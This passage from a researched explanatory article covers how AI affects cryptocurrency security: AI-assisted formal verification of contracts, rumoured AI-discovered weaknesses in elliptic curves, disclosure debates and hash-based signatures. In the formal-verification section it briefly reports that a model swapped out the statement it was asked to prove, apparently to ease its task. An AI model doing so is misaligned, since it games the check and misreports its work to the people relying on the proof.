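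Part of his case comes from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which argues that a program has a limited number of defects and that defenders can now hope to find them all. Once a flaw is repaired, attackers can no longer use it. In the example with 20 flaws, a second search as good as the first would cut each flaw's chance of surviving to 1 percent, and a third would cut it to 0.1 percent. The developers would then have a 98 percent chance of having found all 20.

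This calculation assumes that each search's mistakes are independent, but a model tends to miss the same flaws repeatedly, so developers would need to use different models and methods. The calculation also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but Buterin himself expects AI to produce a lot of hasty code with more bugs.

Buterin returned to the subject in September, in an exchange with Liron Shapira, an investor who comments on AI risk (Crowdfund Insider, 2026). Shapira gave a 50 percent chance that bitcoin would lose at least half its price within two years because AI would undermine "what people imagined were its security or robustness guarantees." Buterin disagreed, saying he was optimistic about long-term security and saw the transition as the main problem. He thought the chance of an actual break in Bitcoin's hash functions or mining system was "tiny".

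Buterin added that roughly 90 percent of his wealth already depended on him being right. That suggests he is sincere, but it also gives him a reason to want other people to stay confident. The price of bitcoin would be a poor test of whether he is right, because it could halve for reasons unrelated to AI, or hold steady while thieves emptied hundreds of small contracts on other networks.

His prediction also has a large exception. He expects Bitcoin to deal well with problems "that do not require social consensus", such as bugs that a software update can fix, but replacing Bitcoin's signature scheme would require its users to agree.

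### Proving a small contract correct

Buterin's optimism rests heavily on formal verification. As Common Prefix's *Blockchains and Formal Verification* describes it, a developer starts with the code and a specification, a fairly short, machine-readable definition of what the code should do. The developer then has to prove that the code always does what the specification requires.

Suppose a contract works like a simple savings bank. It accepts ether, keeps a balance for each customer, and lets customers withdraw. Its developers want to prove that it never tries to pay out more than it holds. Let H be the ether it holds and S the sum of all the customers' balances. The developers start by proving a slightly stronger rule:

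S ≤ H

When the contract is new, both numbers are zero, so the rule holds. A deposit raises both by the same amount. For a withdrawal, the code checks that the customer isn't asking for more than their balance, then lowers both numbers by the same amount. No action can break the rule, so it holds after any sequence of deposits and withdrawals. A permitted withdrawal is never larger than the customer's balance, which is never larger than S, which is never larger than H, so the contract always has enough to pay.

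An ordinary test would try some sequences of deposits and withdrawals, perhaps thousands. The proof covers all of them.

A mistake in the code would stop the proof from going through. Suppose the contract sent the money before lowering the balance, as in the DAO. H would then fall before S did, so S could be larger than H while the recipient's own code was running. The developers would discover the error when they couldn't prove that step.

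A person can check the argument for a contract this small by eye, but developers of large programs write the proof in a language such as Lean and have a computer check every step. Buterin notes that machine-checked proofs have existed for nearly 60 years but never became popular, because they are tedious to write and hard to read.

AI may remove much of that tedium. Language models make mistakes, but the checker rejects any proof with a wrong step, so a model can keep trying for hours without supervision. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected formal verification to become "vastly cheaper", so much so that developers might not need to read AI-written code. As early support for this, Willison (2025) cited a March 2025 study in which the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave promising results in three verification languages. Buterin has since found that Claude and DeepSeek's model can write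 proofs, and he has run a smaller model on his laptop.

Writing proofs also seems to make models better at finding bugs. Category Labs' *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) reports that frontier models often missed bugs in the company's software for the Monad blockchain when asked to review the code in the ordinary way, but found them when asked to construct proofs about it. This is probably because a proof has to deal with awkward cases that a reviewer can skim past. The result is promising, but it is one team's experience with its own code and not a measurement of the effect.

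Buterin thinks formal verification works best when the goal is much simpler than the code. Ben-Sasson's STARKs are a good example because the software is very complicated, but its main security property fits in one sentence: if a STARK shows that program P turns input x into output y, then either P(x) really equals y or somebody has broken the hash function. The Arklib project is trying to prove this for a complete implementation. Another project, evm-asm, is building a fast version of the engine that runs Ethereum's contracts and proving that it behaves exactly like a slower, human-readable version.

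Proofs about a whole system could also catch errors in how its parts interact, which people often miss when they review each part separately. StarkWare, Ben-Sasson's company, began a project to check proofs in Lean several years ago, so it already uses one remedy for faulty code.

### What a proof leaves out

The savings bank's rule doesn't cover who may withdraw. If a mistake in the code let Eve take 10 ETH from Alice's balance, S and H would both fall by 10, so the rule would still hold and the proof would be correct even though Alice had lost her money. The developers could add a second rule that only Alice can lower her balance, but they would have to think of it first.

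Writing down everything that matters is much harder for a lending contract. Whether a loan is safe depends on market prices, and a thief who manipulates a price may be able to take money while obeying every rule in the specification. In the conference talk *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs* (2026), Yoichi Hirai recommends simpler programming languages that a few pages can describe, so that anyone interested can compare the definitions with what they know.

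A developer of the testing library Hypothesis is more sceptical of formal verification in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The developer argues that AI models are far too large for anyone to prove useful things about them, though a contract of a few hundred lines avoids that problem. The developer also objects that there is a gap between a specification and the real world, which is a problem for even the smallest contract.

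AI can widen this gap. Buterin reports that his model once replaced the statement he had asked it to prove, apparently to make its task easier. The checker could not detect the change, because it only tests whether a proof establishes the statement it is given. Somebody still has to read that statement, and Buterin admits that one of his own, about a hash-based signature scheme, was barely readable.

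Developers also tend to prove only part of a system. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* acknowledges that some of libcrux, the firm's cryptographic library, remains unproved, and the firm documents which parts. Buterin describes an error that Filippo Valsorda reported in November 2025, in which part of libcrux produced different public keys and signatures on different computers from the same input. The error was in code that the proofs didn't fully cover. In another case, a formally verified compiler, a program that translates code into processor instructions, sometimes printed "and" where it should have printed "nand", the opposite instruction. Its developers learned of the mistake from randomly generated test programs.

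Buterin therefore treats proofs as one of several ways for developers to state what they want. They can also write tests, or a second version of the program, and have a computer check that everything agrees. Each addition makes a shared mistake less likely, although he concedes that even ten provably equivalent versions of Ethereum's engine could contain the same fatal flaw.

The proof does not cover people or devices. Binance's signing service could have met a perfect specification and still approved the thieves' withdrawals, since the requests came through trusted tools. In the longer term, Buterin proposes proving the correctness of a small "secure core", which would include parts of the operating system and eventually the hardware, and running everything else in isolated areas with as few permissions as possible. This might have stopped the malicious job assignment that a Binance engineer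 opened from spreading. But somebody must have the authority to move an exchange's money, and thieves can still deceive that person.

### Who gets there first

Defenders gain most if they get a strong model before thieves do. Willison notes that Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers under Project Glasswing. The head start can be short if people are ready to use it, as Hornby was, but a project with nobody in his position could gain nothing from even a year. Thieves will also catch up as publicly downloadable models improve.

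Finding a flaw early helps only if the fix reaches the people who need it. THORChain, a service for exchanging coins between blockchains, lost $10.8 million in May through an already-known vulnerability in the scheme its vaults used to share control of a private key among several computers. A better AI model would have given the developers little information that they couldn't already have read.

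Money also affects which contracts get checked. At the costs Xiao and colleagues measured in October 2025, a thief searching contracts for flaws would break even if the average flaw was worth $1,738. An honest researcher who did the same search for a reward of 10 percent of the money at risk would break even only if the average flaw exposed $17,380. If the average flaw exposed an amount between those two figures, only thieves would profit from searching.

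Owners can fill that gap because they only have to scan their own contracts. The search across thousands of contracts found a flaw in about 1 in 1,425. At that rate, an owner with $100,000 exposed has an expected loss of about $70, so a $1.22 scan is well worth buying. But if the scan reports a possible flaw, an engineer has to spend an afternoon working out whether it is real, which costs far more than the scan. That supports Chaliasos's expectation that checking will become the bottleneck for defenders.

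AI auditors have already proved useful. Besides the OpenVM flaw, zkSecurity's tools found vulnerabilities in CIRCL, a cryptographic library from the internet company Cloudflare, and in a Bron Labs library for computations that several parties carry out together. The tools also missed some bugs that the firm found later. These misses matter much more to defenders than to attackers, because one remaining bug can be enough for an attack. Chaliasos makes that point himself, yet he calls the misses irrelevant to both sides.

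He therefore recommends several defenses together. Projects would run cheap tests and AI tools continuously, pay experts to review the hardest parts more than once, and save formal verification for the properties that matter most. Whenever someone found a bug, the developers would also update their AI tools to look for similar ones. He thinks the most careful projects could work this way within months, but expects the wider change to take a few years.

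Large projects can afford this. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, has doubled its protocol security team. That should help protect the software that everyone on Ethereum shares, but developers of individual contracts remain responsible for their own code. A retired contract like Aztec Connect may have nobody to run even a $1.22 scan, and its remaining depositors' safest option is to withdraw their money.

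## Whether AI could break the keys themselves before quantum computers do

Even flawless code would not protect Bob if someone learned to calculate his private key from his public one. Quantum computers have been the usual candidate for doing this, but an AI might first find a method that works on ordinary computers. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the affected schemes.

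### A private key in small numbers

Bob's public key is the point kG, where k is his private key and G is a published point. Bitcoin's curve consists of the points (x, y) for which y² and x³ + 7 leave the same remainder when divided by a fixed 256-bit prime number. In a toy version that uses 43 as the prime, the point (2, 12) is on the curve because 12² is 144, which leaves a remainder of 15, and 2³ + 7 is also 15.

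With (2, 12) as G, the rule for adding points gives this sequence:

| Copies of G | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | (2, 12) | (7, 7) | (35, 21) | (21, 18) | (12, 12) | (29, 31) |

The points jump around in no obvious order, and after 31 additions the sequence starts again.

Suppose Bob's private key is 11. His wallet doubles G to get 2G, doubles that to get 4G, and doubles again to get 8G. It then adds 8G, 2G and G to get (40, 25), after five steps in total. Eve, who knows G and sees (40, 25), can work through G, 2G, 3G and so on until she finds a match at 11G, which takes a few minutes with a pencil. With a 256-bit key, Bob's wallet needs at most about 510 steps, while Eve's list has roughly 10^77 entries.

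The best known method for ordinary computers is faster than working through the list. Eve generates many points and waits for two of them to match. A match comes surprisingly early, just as a group of only 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share a birthday. The work grows with the square root of the number of possible keys, and that square root is about 6 on the toy curve and 2^128 on Bitcoin's. On Bitcoin's curve, a billion computers each taking a billion steps a second would need around 11 trillion years.

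Cryptographers describe this as 128 bits of security. Cook (2026) explains in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* that the number of bits is the length of the key that would take equally long to find by brute force in AES, a standard encryption scheme. Each bit lost halves an attacker's work.

Researchers have found much faster attacks on some badly chosen curves, which standards now exclude. They have published no such attack on Bitcoin's curve, although elliptic-curve cryptography dates from 1985.

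### A missing machine or a missing algorithm

A quantum computer could find Bob's private key with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, which exploits a hidden repetition. In the toy example, Bob's public key is 11G, so adding *a* copies of G to *b* copies of the public key gives (*a* + 11*b*)G. The result stays the same whenever *b* goes up by 1 and *a* goes down by 11, so anyone who can measure that spacing has found Bob's private key. An ordinary computer has to find a repetition by chance, but a quantum computer can work on many combinations of *a* and *b* at once and make them interfere, as waves do, so that the final measurement gives information about the spacing.

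No existing quantum computer is large enough to run Shor's algorithm against Bitcoin's keys. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which make so many errors that engineers must combine many physical qubits to act as one reliable qubit. Google Quantum AI estimated in March 2026 that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break Bitcoin's curve in minutes. Stone (2026) notes in *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* that this is lower than earlier estimates but still far beyond any existing machine.

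An attack using AI, by contrast, could run on computers that already exist and can be rented, but the AI would first have to discover a fast enough algorithm. Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists, and if it doesn't, a more capable model will not help.

The two dangers also differ in how much a longer key would help against them. The work in Shor's algorithm grows roughly with the cube of the key's length, so a quantum attack on a 384-bit curve would take only about 3.4 times as long as one on a 256-bit curve. With a new method for ordinary computers, the work might grow much faster with key length, in which case a longer key could restore all the lost security.

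### The dispute in October

On October 7, Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, wrote that crypto holders should prepare for the possibility that the signatures protecting their wallets would break before a quantum computer was ready, "in the worst case in months not years." He meant that someone could recover a private key in about a week on existing hardware, such as a large cluster of graphics chips. His main reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. OpenAI had just released solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems.

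Drake was describing a worst case, but many replies treated it as a forecast. Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase, said there was "no evidence whatsoever" that the mathematics of elliptic curves had weakened. He argued that an AI's ability to prove difficult theorems does not show that it can solve the specific problem protecting a private key. Lucien Bourdon, an analyst at the wallet maker Trezor, added that no credible published research had undermined that mathematics.

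The research firm K33 similarly argued that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, would not give anyone an attack. Mathematicians have long designed algorithms on the assumption that the hypothesis is true. A proof would confirm that those algorithms work as expected, but it would not make them any faster.

Lindell's logic is sound, but the lack of published attacks that he relied on would look the same to outsiders if a company had found an attack and kept quiet. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, pointed out on October 22 that OpenAI's 376 new mathematical papers contained no cryptography. He also relayed a report that AI companies had discreetly begun testing whether their internal models could break important cryptographic schemes.

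Vitalik Buterin took a position between the two. He called the risk real and backed preparation, but he didn't recommend rushing to move funds. He said he had lost more to botched migrations than to hacks. Drake advised planning for what he called "bunker mode", in which owners move coins to fresh addresses that have never sent a payment. The Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green shared Drake's concerns.

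Everyone involved had something at stake. Coinbase would suffer if its customers panicked, Trezor sells devices that protect elliptic-curve keys, and Drake is promoting an Ethereum upgrade.

On October 16, Anthropic reported that Claude had worked out how the US government's standard elliptic curves were generated in the late 1990s, a long-standing mystery. Anthropic wrote that the result was "not a cryptographic break" and required no action, and Bitcoin doesn't use those curves. Five days later, on a podcast he co-hosts, Alexander Wissner-Gross nevertheless took the report as a sign that leading models could probably carry out "astonishing inversion attacks" on crypto.

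### What AI has found in cryptography

By October there was better evidence for Drake's view, though it concerned a scheme that no wallet depended on. In July, Anthropic had reported a weakness in HAWK, the proposed quantum-resistant signature scheme. Claude Mythos Preview found it in roughly 60 hours with little human help, after experts had reviewed HAWK for two years and missed it. Birch reports that the work needed to recover a key in the smallest test version fell from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK from NIST's selection process.

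Birch puts the computing cost at around $100,000, presumably for the search, because the attack on the test version takes only a few hours on a single server. A similar discovery about Bitcoin's curve would be worth far more to a thief. But HAWK has had only two years of review, while mathematicians have studied elliptic curves for four decades, so success against HAWK is weaker evidence about older schemes than the low cost might suggest.

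In November, Google DeepMind reported progress in attacking outdated, 1024-bit keys for RSA, a widely used scheme that relies on factoring being slow. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found cheaper ways to forge signatures made with these keys and to factor the keys themselves. Keys of 2048 bits and longer remain secure. Bitcoin and Ethereum don't use RSA for signatures, so the work doesn't directly affect wallets, but the websites and software updates that wallet owners trust often rely on RSA.

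Anthropic announced its theoretical attack on lattices on November 30. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. According to an account unverified at the time, the attack reduced the computation needed to break one group of lattice schemes from exponential to "quasi-polynomial".

A made-up example shows how such a change can greatly speed up an attack in theory without making it practical. Suppose one attack needs 2^n steps, where n is the size of the problem, and another needs n^(log₂ n). At n = 16, both need 65,536 steps. At n = 1,024, the first needs 2^1024 steps and the second needs 2^100, which is far fewer but still too many for anyone to carry out. Real attacks also have hidden overheads that can add to the work required.

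Cryptographers disagreed about what to conclude. Drake thought the result could damage confidence in lattice standards even without a working attack, because researchers tend to improve on a method once they have it. Filippo Valsorda found it almost reassuring in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), because it suggested that AI companies had examined the leading lattice standards and this was the best they could do. His argument works only if the companies publish their best results, and two days later it became clear that they don't always do so.

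### The weakness nobody has named

Rumors had been building since the last weekend of November. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer shared a link to a page where 21 cryptography experts were due to publish a statement. Elon Musk said he had heard that an AI company might have broken 2048-bit RSA, and Germany's cybersecurity agency announced on November 30 that it was reviewing such claims.

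On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It cited recent discoveries, which AI companies had disclosed to the government, affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use." Eight technology companies backed the call. The same day, the NSA and two other US government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat."

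*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected reactions to an undisclosed discovery. British officials confirmed that it existed but saw no immediate threat. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, called it "a big deal", and told people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

Valsorda reasoned from the NSA's wording that the discovery had to be an attack for ordinary computers, because a better quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a machine to run it, and the agency mentioned no progress on machines. The NSA had also told organizations to look for several kinds of cryptography in their systems, including every elliptic curve except two large ones, of 384 and 521 bits, but not RSA. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought."

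In *What do we do with keys?* (2026), Matthew Garrett, a security developer who stresses that he is not a cryptographer, urged caution about the NSA's list. The agency normally recommends only one algorithm from each family, so an algorithm left off the list isn't necessarily insecure. It had also preferred 384-bit curves for years, so on that reading only the urgency is new.

A detail in the advisory supports Valsorda's conclusion. The NSA accepts that some older systems may still need 2048-bit RSA, which by the usual estimate gives about 112 bits of security, compared with 128 for a 256-bit curve with no hidden weakness. It would be odd to worry about the curve, the stronger of the two, unless it had been weakened. But the agency may just have been realistic about old equipment, so Valsorda's conclusion remains an inference. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) agrees with him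 about the most common 256-bit curve, but on how badly it is weakened says "No idea", because no public paper describes the weakness.

Even if he is right, Bitcoin's curve might not share the problem. The NSA didn't name that curve, and Valsorda discusses two others. An attack that works on any 256-bit curve would work on Bitcoin's, but one that relies on a peculiarity of another curve might not. Bitcoin's curve has an unusual built-in shortcut that speeds up legitimate calculations, and Drake thinks this may make it more vulnerable.

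### What 85 bits would mean

By December 5, Cook had heard more specific speculation that a new algorithm reduced the security of an elliptic-curve key from half its length in bits to a third, but left RSA's security unchanged. A 256-bit curve would then give about 85 bits of security instead of 128. Ben-Sasson's claim two days later about an attack taking n^1/3 steps describes the same reduction. The two reports may well have a common source, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation, and what happened to the RSA rumor is a reason not to trust either.

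If the figure is correct, the billion computers that would need 11 trillion years for 2^128 steps could finish 2^85 in about 15 months. Nobody has a billion computers available for this, but specialized chips would be more efficient. Cook compares the energy required to that needed to boil a lake, and estimates that it might cost around $100 million, with a plausible range from $10 million to $1 billion. Building the chips would cost extra.

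Drake thinks 100 bits would still be too much for any government, 80 bits could be within a government's reach, and a large cluster of graphics chips could manage about 60, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026). On this scale, 85 bits is just beyond a government's reach, since it takes 32 times as much work as 80. It takes about 34 million times as much work as 60, so the rumored attack would not be a break in the sense he used in October.

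It would still be alarming, because a first attack is rarely the best one. Another improvement of the same kind could make the attack affordable to ordinary criminals. A longer key would help in the meantime. Under the rumored attack, a 384-bit curve would provide 128 bits of security, which is what people previously thought a 256-bit curve provided.

### How much to tell the public

On December 5, the two companies confirmed part of the story in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were "in the underlying mathematics", did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to the recent work on lattices. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but they now planned to migrate their own systems in the first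 half of 2027 instead of several years later.

Their haste is probably the most informative part, because a company that expected security to erode only slowly would have little reason to rebuild its systems within months. But it is weak evidence about wallets. Both companies have secrets that an enemy could record now and decrypt later, so they are more cautious than a payment system needs to be.

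The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and named no algorithm. Buterin complained about how vague such disclosure was. It left crypto owners unable to tell whether to move their coins as the price fell, and people acted on the guesses of whoever sounded best informed. Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that bitcoin had reached a two-year low by December 3.

The companies had a reason to be vague. If they named the weak scheme, every capable research group would know where to look and that there is a weakness to find, which may be the hardest thing to know in advance. Much of that information had already come out through the NSA's list.

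Drake suggested a compromise: a company could show that a break is possible without revealing how it works. It could do this with a shorter key. On a 160-bit curve, the best published method needs about 2^80 steps, while the rumored one would need around 2^53, which is well within reach of a modern data center. Anyone who recovered the private key for a 160-bit challenge set by outsiders would show that they had a new method. Owners of crypto could then plan for a known danger.

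The US government seems to have wanted less research as well as less disclosure. The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had already told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet," according to a report from The Information quoted by int08h.

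In their statement, the companies announced no pause. They wrote that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work in cryptography. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that attempts to break cryptography strengthen it. She favors careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) reports that she doesn't think the findings show that current encryption is failing.

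Her argument is strong as long as defenders use the time they gain. Drake estimates that publicly downloadable models lag about nine months behind the companies' unreleased ones. If that holds for mathematics, somebody outside these companies could repeat the discovery within a year. The two companies should have finished their own migration by then, but the nine months began when they made the discovery, on a date they won't disclose, so some of that time has already passed.

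### Which coins would go first

A Bitcoin address normally contains only a hash of the public key, so Eve doesn't have the key itself, kG, to attack until Bob first spends from the address. That payment puts the key on the ledger permanently.

Rafael Schultze-Kraft, a co-founder of the data firm Glassnode, has counted about 6.26 million bitcoin at addresses whose public keys are visible. That is roughly 31 percent of the supply, up from 24.8 percent in early 2021. About 4.33 million are exposed because their owners kept receiving coins at addresses they had already spent from. Another 1.94 million are exposed by the type of address. These include about 1.71 million at very old addresses, many of which date from when Bitcoin payments commonly recorded the public key directly.

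Ethereum users are in a worse position, because most keep a single address for years and expose its public key with their first payment. The danger also extends beyond wallets, since Ethereum's validators sign with another elliptic-curve scheme and many zero-knowledge proofs, including those in Zcash's Ironwood pool, depend on elliptic curves too. Someone who broke the curves behind those proofs could counterfeit coins, even though the developers have formally verified the code.

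Drake expects thieves to start with coins whose keys are already public, including thousands linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified inventor. The cost of the rumored attack makes that less certain. Many of the oldest addresses hold 50 bitcoin, worth about $4 million at September's price of roughly $80,000 each. If recovering one key costs $100 million, a thief would lose heavily on each of these addresses. An address would need to hold at least 1,250 bitcoin for the thief to break even, so the likelier targets would be large addresses that exchanges and funds have reused. This would change if a method could attack many keys for little more than the cost of one.

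A thief could also make money without selling the coins. On the same podcast as Wissner-Gross, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya imagined someone betting that bitcoin's price would fall, draining Satoshi's wallet, and then announcing the theft. With a large enough bet, even a 50-bitcoin address might be worth attacking, because the thief would profit from the fall in price.

Drake wrote in early December that people with less than $10 million in crypto didn't need to do anything except watch out for scams. Cook suspects that Drake had reached a similar estimate of the attack's cost. The advice would be out of date as soon as someone found a cheaper attack.

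Fresh addresses protect coins only until their owner spends them. When Bob pays Alice, his public key is visible while the payment waits to be confirmed, usually for at least several minutes on Bitcoin. An attacker who could calculate his private key in that time could send the coins elsewhere first. An attack that takes a week would be too slow, but a quantum computer of the kind Google describes might be fast enough.

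Hours after the NSA's warning, four wallets that had been inactive since Bitcoin's first year each sent 50 bitcoin to newer, safer types of address. The ledger can't show whether the original owners signed those payments, but worried owners are the simpler explanation, because they would move their coins to safer addresses.

### Who puts AI first

| | Quantum computers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What it breaks | Elliptic curves and RSA, once a large enough machine exists | Only schemes for which it finds a method: so far HAWK, 1024-bit RSA in part, and some undisclosed cryptography now in use |
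| What it needs | Fewer than 500,000 physical qubits for Bitcoin's curve, by Google's estimate | A new algorithm, which may not exist, and enough ordinary computers to run it |
| How much notice it gives | Probably years, if companies build the machines in public | Possibly none, unless the discoverer chooses to warn people |

Drake put AI ahead of quantum computers in October, mainly because of its progress in mathematics. Wissner-Gross did too, telling listeners, "It's not quantum that's going to disrupt you. It's AI solving math." Prince, who had been briefed on the findings, suggested in December that "post-AI" might be a better name for post-quantum standards. Valsorda reached a similar view from the NSA's documents. He still expects quantum computers to arrive, so he regards RSA and larger curves as temporary measures.

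Drake ranked RSA first, ahead of elliptic curves, among the schemes AI was likely to break, but if Valsorda has read the NSA correctly, the curves weakened first. That would support Drake's broader prediction about AI, but it would be bad news for the network he works on, which depends on the curves. It would also suggest that even well-informed people can't predict where an AI will find a weakness.

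The December 5 statement establishes that AI has found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography in use today, before anyone has built a quantum computer able to threaten it. Lindell's "no evidence whatsoever" therefore no longer holds for deployed cryptography as a whole, though it may still hold for Bitcoin's curve. The stronger claim, that someone could use AI's discoveries to take Bob's coins before a quantum computer could, depends on which scheme is weak and how much an attack would cost. The people who know these details have not disclosed them, and nobody has publicly recovered a real wallet's private key using either AI's discoveries or a quantum computer.

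## Hash-based cryptography as the proposed remedy

If someone learned to compute private keys from public keys on elliptic curves, cryptocurrency users would need a signature scheme that doesn't rely on those curves. Ben-Sasson proposes building signatures and proofs from hash functions, which Bitcoin and Ethereum already use to make addresses and link blocks.

### Why hash functions

Shor's algorithm relies on regularities in elliptic curves, such as the fact that the points 3G and 8G always add up to 11G. A hash function scrambles its input over many rounds until no useful relation is left, so an attacker learns nothing about the hash of 11 from the hashes of 3 and 8.

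Quantum computers would weaken hash functions only moderately. Project Eleven, a company that works on protecting crypto from quantum computers, explains that the best known quantum method, Grover's algorithm, reduces the number of steps in a brute-force search to its square root. Finding an input for a given 256-bit hash would take about 2^128 steps instead of 2^256, still far too many to be feasible.

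Hashes also have a theoretical advantage. Every digital signature scheme needs a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and the computer scientist John Rompel proved in 1990 that any such function is enough to build a signature scheme. Hash-based signatures therefore assume as little as any signature scheme can. If no such function existed, lattice-based and elliptic-curve signatures would fail too.

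Rompel's theorem doesn't show which hash functions are secure, and researchers have broken some. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found two inputs with the same MD5 hash in 2004, and researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI did the same for SHA-1 in 2017. Both functions had patterns that mathematicians could exploit. Still, nobody has published a practical way to work back from an MD5 hash to an input, and designers can build hash-based signatures that stay secure even if someone finds two inputs with the same hash.

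Some hash functions also have more structure than others. Poseidon, which Starknet has used, consists of a small number of arithmetic steps because these take little computation to check inside a zero-knowledge proof. The Ethereum Foundation considered Poseidon, BLAKE2, BLAKE3, SHA2-256 and Keccak-256 for Ethereum's move to hash-based cryptography. On November 24, its researchers recommended Keccak-256, which Ethereum already uses for addresses. Danga (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'*, reports that the researchers rejected BLAKE3, though it is faster to prove, because fewer people had tried to break it and it used only seven rounds. They wanted a security margin so wide that "breaking the hash would require completely new cryptanalysis."

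That choice supports Ben-Sasson's reasoning better than his remark that hash functions have no structure. The researchers gave up some speed for a function that many people had attacked without success. But AI has recently produced new cryptanalysis, so even a wide security margin does not guarantee security.

### A signature that works once

Leslie Lamport described the simplest hash-based signature in the 1970s. Suppose Bob wants to sign a three-bit message. He picks six secret numbers, two for each bit, and publishes the hash of each one as his public key.

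| | First bit | Second bit | Third bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret to reveal for 0 | 83 | 17 | 52 |
| Secret to reveal for 1 | 46 | 29 | 71 |

To sign 101, Bob reveals 46, 17 and 71. Anyone can hash these three numbers and compare the results with the hashes he published. Eve can't change the message to 111, because she would need 29 and has only its hash. In practice each secret is a random 256-bit number, so she can't guess it.

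Bob must not use the same key again. If he also signs 110, he reveals 46, 29 and 52. Eve then has both secrets for each of the second and third bits, so she can sign 100 and 111 as well.

A real payment is longer than three bits, so the wallet hashes it first and signs the 256-bit result. Bob would need 512 secrets, and each signature would reveal 256 of them, which take up 8,192 bytes, compared with about 64 bytes for an elliptic-curve signature.

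A refinement called a Winternitz signature cuts this to roughly a quarter. Bob signs four bits at a time, treating them as a number from 0 to 15. He publishes the result of hashing a secret 15 times. To sign the number 9, he reveals the result after nine rounds, and the checker hashes it six more times to see whether it matches the published value. Eve could hash it once more to turn the 9 into a 10, so Bob also signs a checksum that falls whenever one of the numbers rises. To lower the checksum, Eve would have to run the hash function backwards. The standard version needs 67 of these chains of hashes, for a total of 2,144 bytes.

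### From many keys to one

To make more than one payment, Bob can prepare eight one-time keys and hash the public half of each. He then hashes the eight results in pairs to get four, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes the last pair to get one. The final hash, or root, serves as his lasting public key.

When Bob signs with the fifth key, he has to show that it belongs to the tree. He supplies the hash of the sixth key, the hash covering the seventh and eighth, and the hash covering the first four. The checker combines these with the fifth key and confirms that the result matches the root. Each doubling of the number of keys adds one hash to the signature, so a tree with about a million keys adds 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Ralph Merkle invented these trees, and the best-known modern version of the scheme is XMSS, the eXtended Merkle Signature Scheme.

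Bob's wallet now has to record which keys it has used. If he restores it from an old backup, it may reuse a key and give Eve the secrets she needs. This matters less for Ethereum's validators, because they vote on a fixed schedule and can tie each key to a particular time. The Ethereum Foundation plans to have them use leanXMSS, a version of XMSS.

Ordinary wallets need a scheme that tolerates some key reuse. SPHINCS+, which NIST standardized as SLH-DSA, uses a tree so large that a wallet can pick a place in it at random, and each key at the bottom can safely sign a few messages. The wallet doesn't have to record which keys it has used, but the signatures are larger.

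### How a STARK proves a computation

A signature proves that Bob approved a payment, while a ZK-STARK proves that a computer carried out a calculation correctly, without the checker having to repeat it. The calculation may cover thousands of payments, but the method also works on very small calculations. Suppose the claim is that a computer, the prover, started with 1, doubled it three times and got 8.

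The prover first writes the calculation as a table of four numbers, 1, 2, 4 and 8. It treats these as heights on a graph at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. Exactly one cubic curve passes through all four points, and the prover reads further heights off that curve. The second row below shows what happens if the prover lies and gives the last result as 9 instead of 8.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
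|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest table, extended | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 26 | 42 | 64 |
| False table, extended | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 19 | 36 | 62 | 99 |

The extra numbers no longer double, and they don't have to, because their purpose is to spread any error. One false entry in the original table changes every number after it, so a checker who looks at a few random places has a good chance of finding a wrong one.

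Next, the prover builds a hash tree over the extended list and publishes the root. From then on, the prover can't alter an entry without changing the root.

The checker also needs to test the rule that each number is double the one before. If the rule holds, the next number minus twice the current one is zero at positions 0, 1 and 2. A curve that is zero at those three positions must be a multiple of x(x − 1)(x − 2), where x is the position. Dividing the curve by that product should therefore give another simple curve, which for a table this short has to be a constant.

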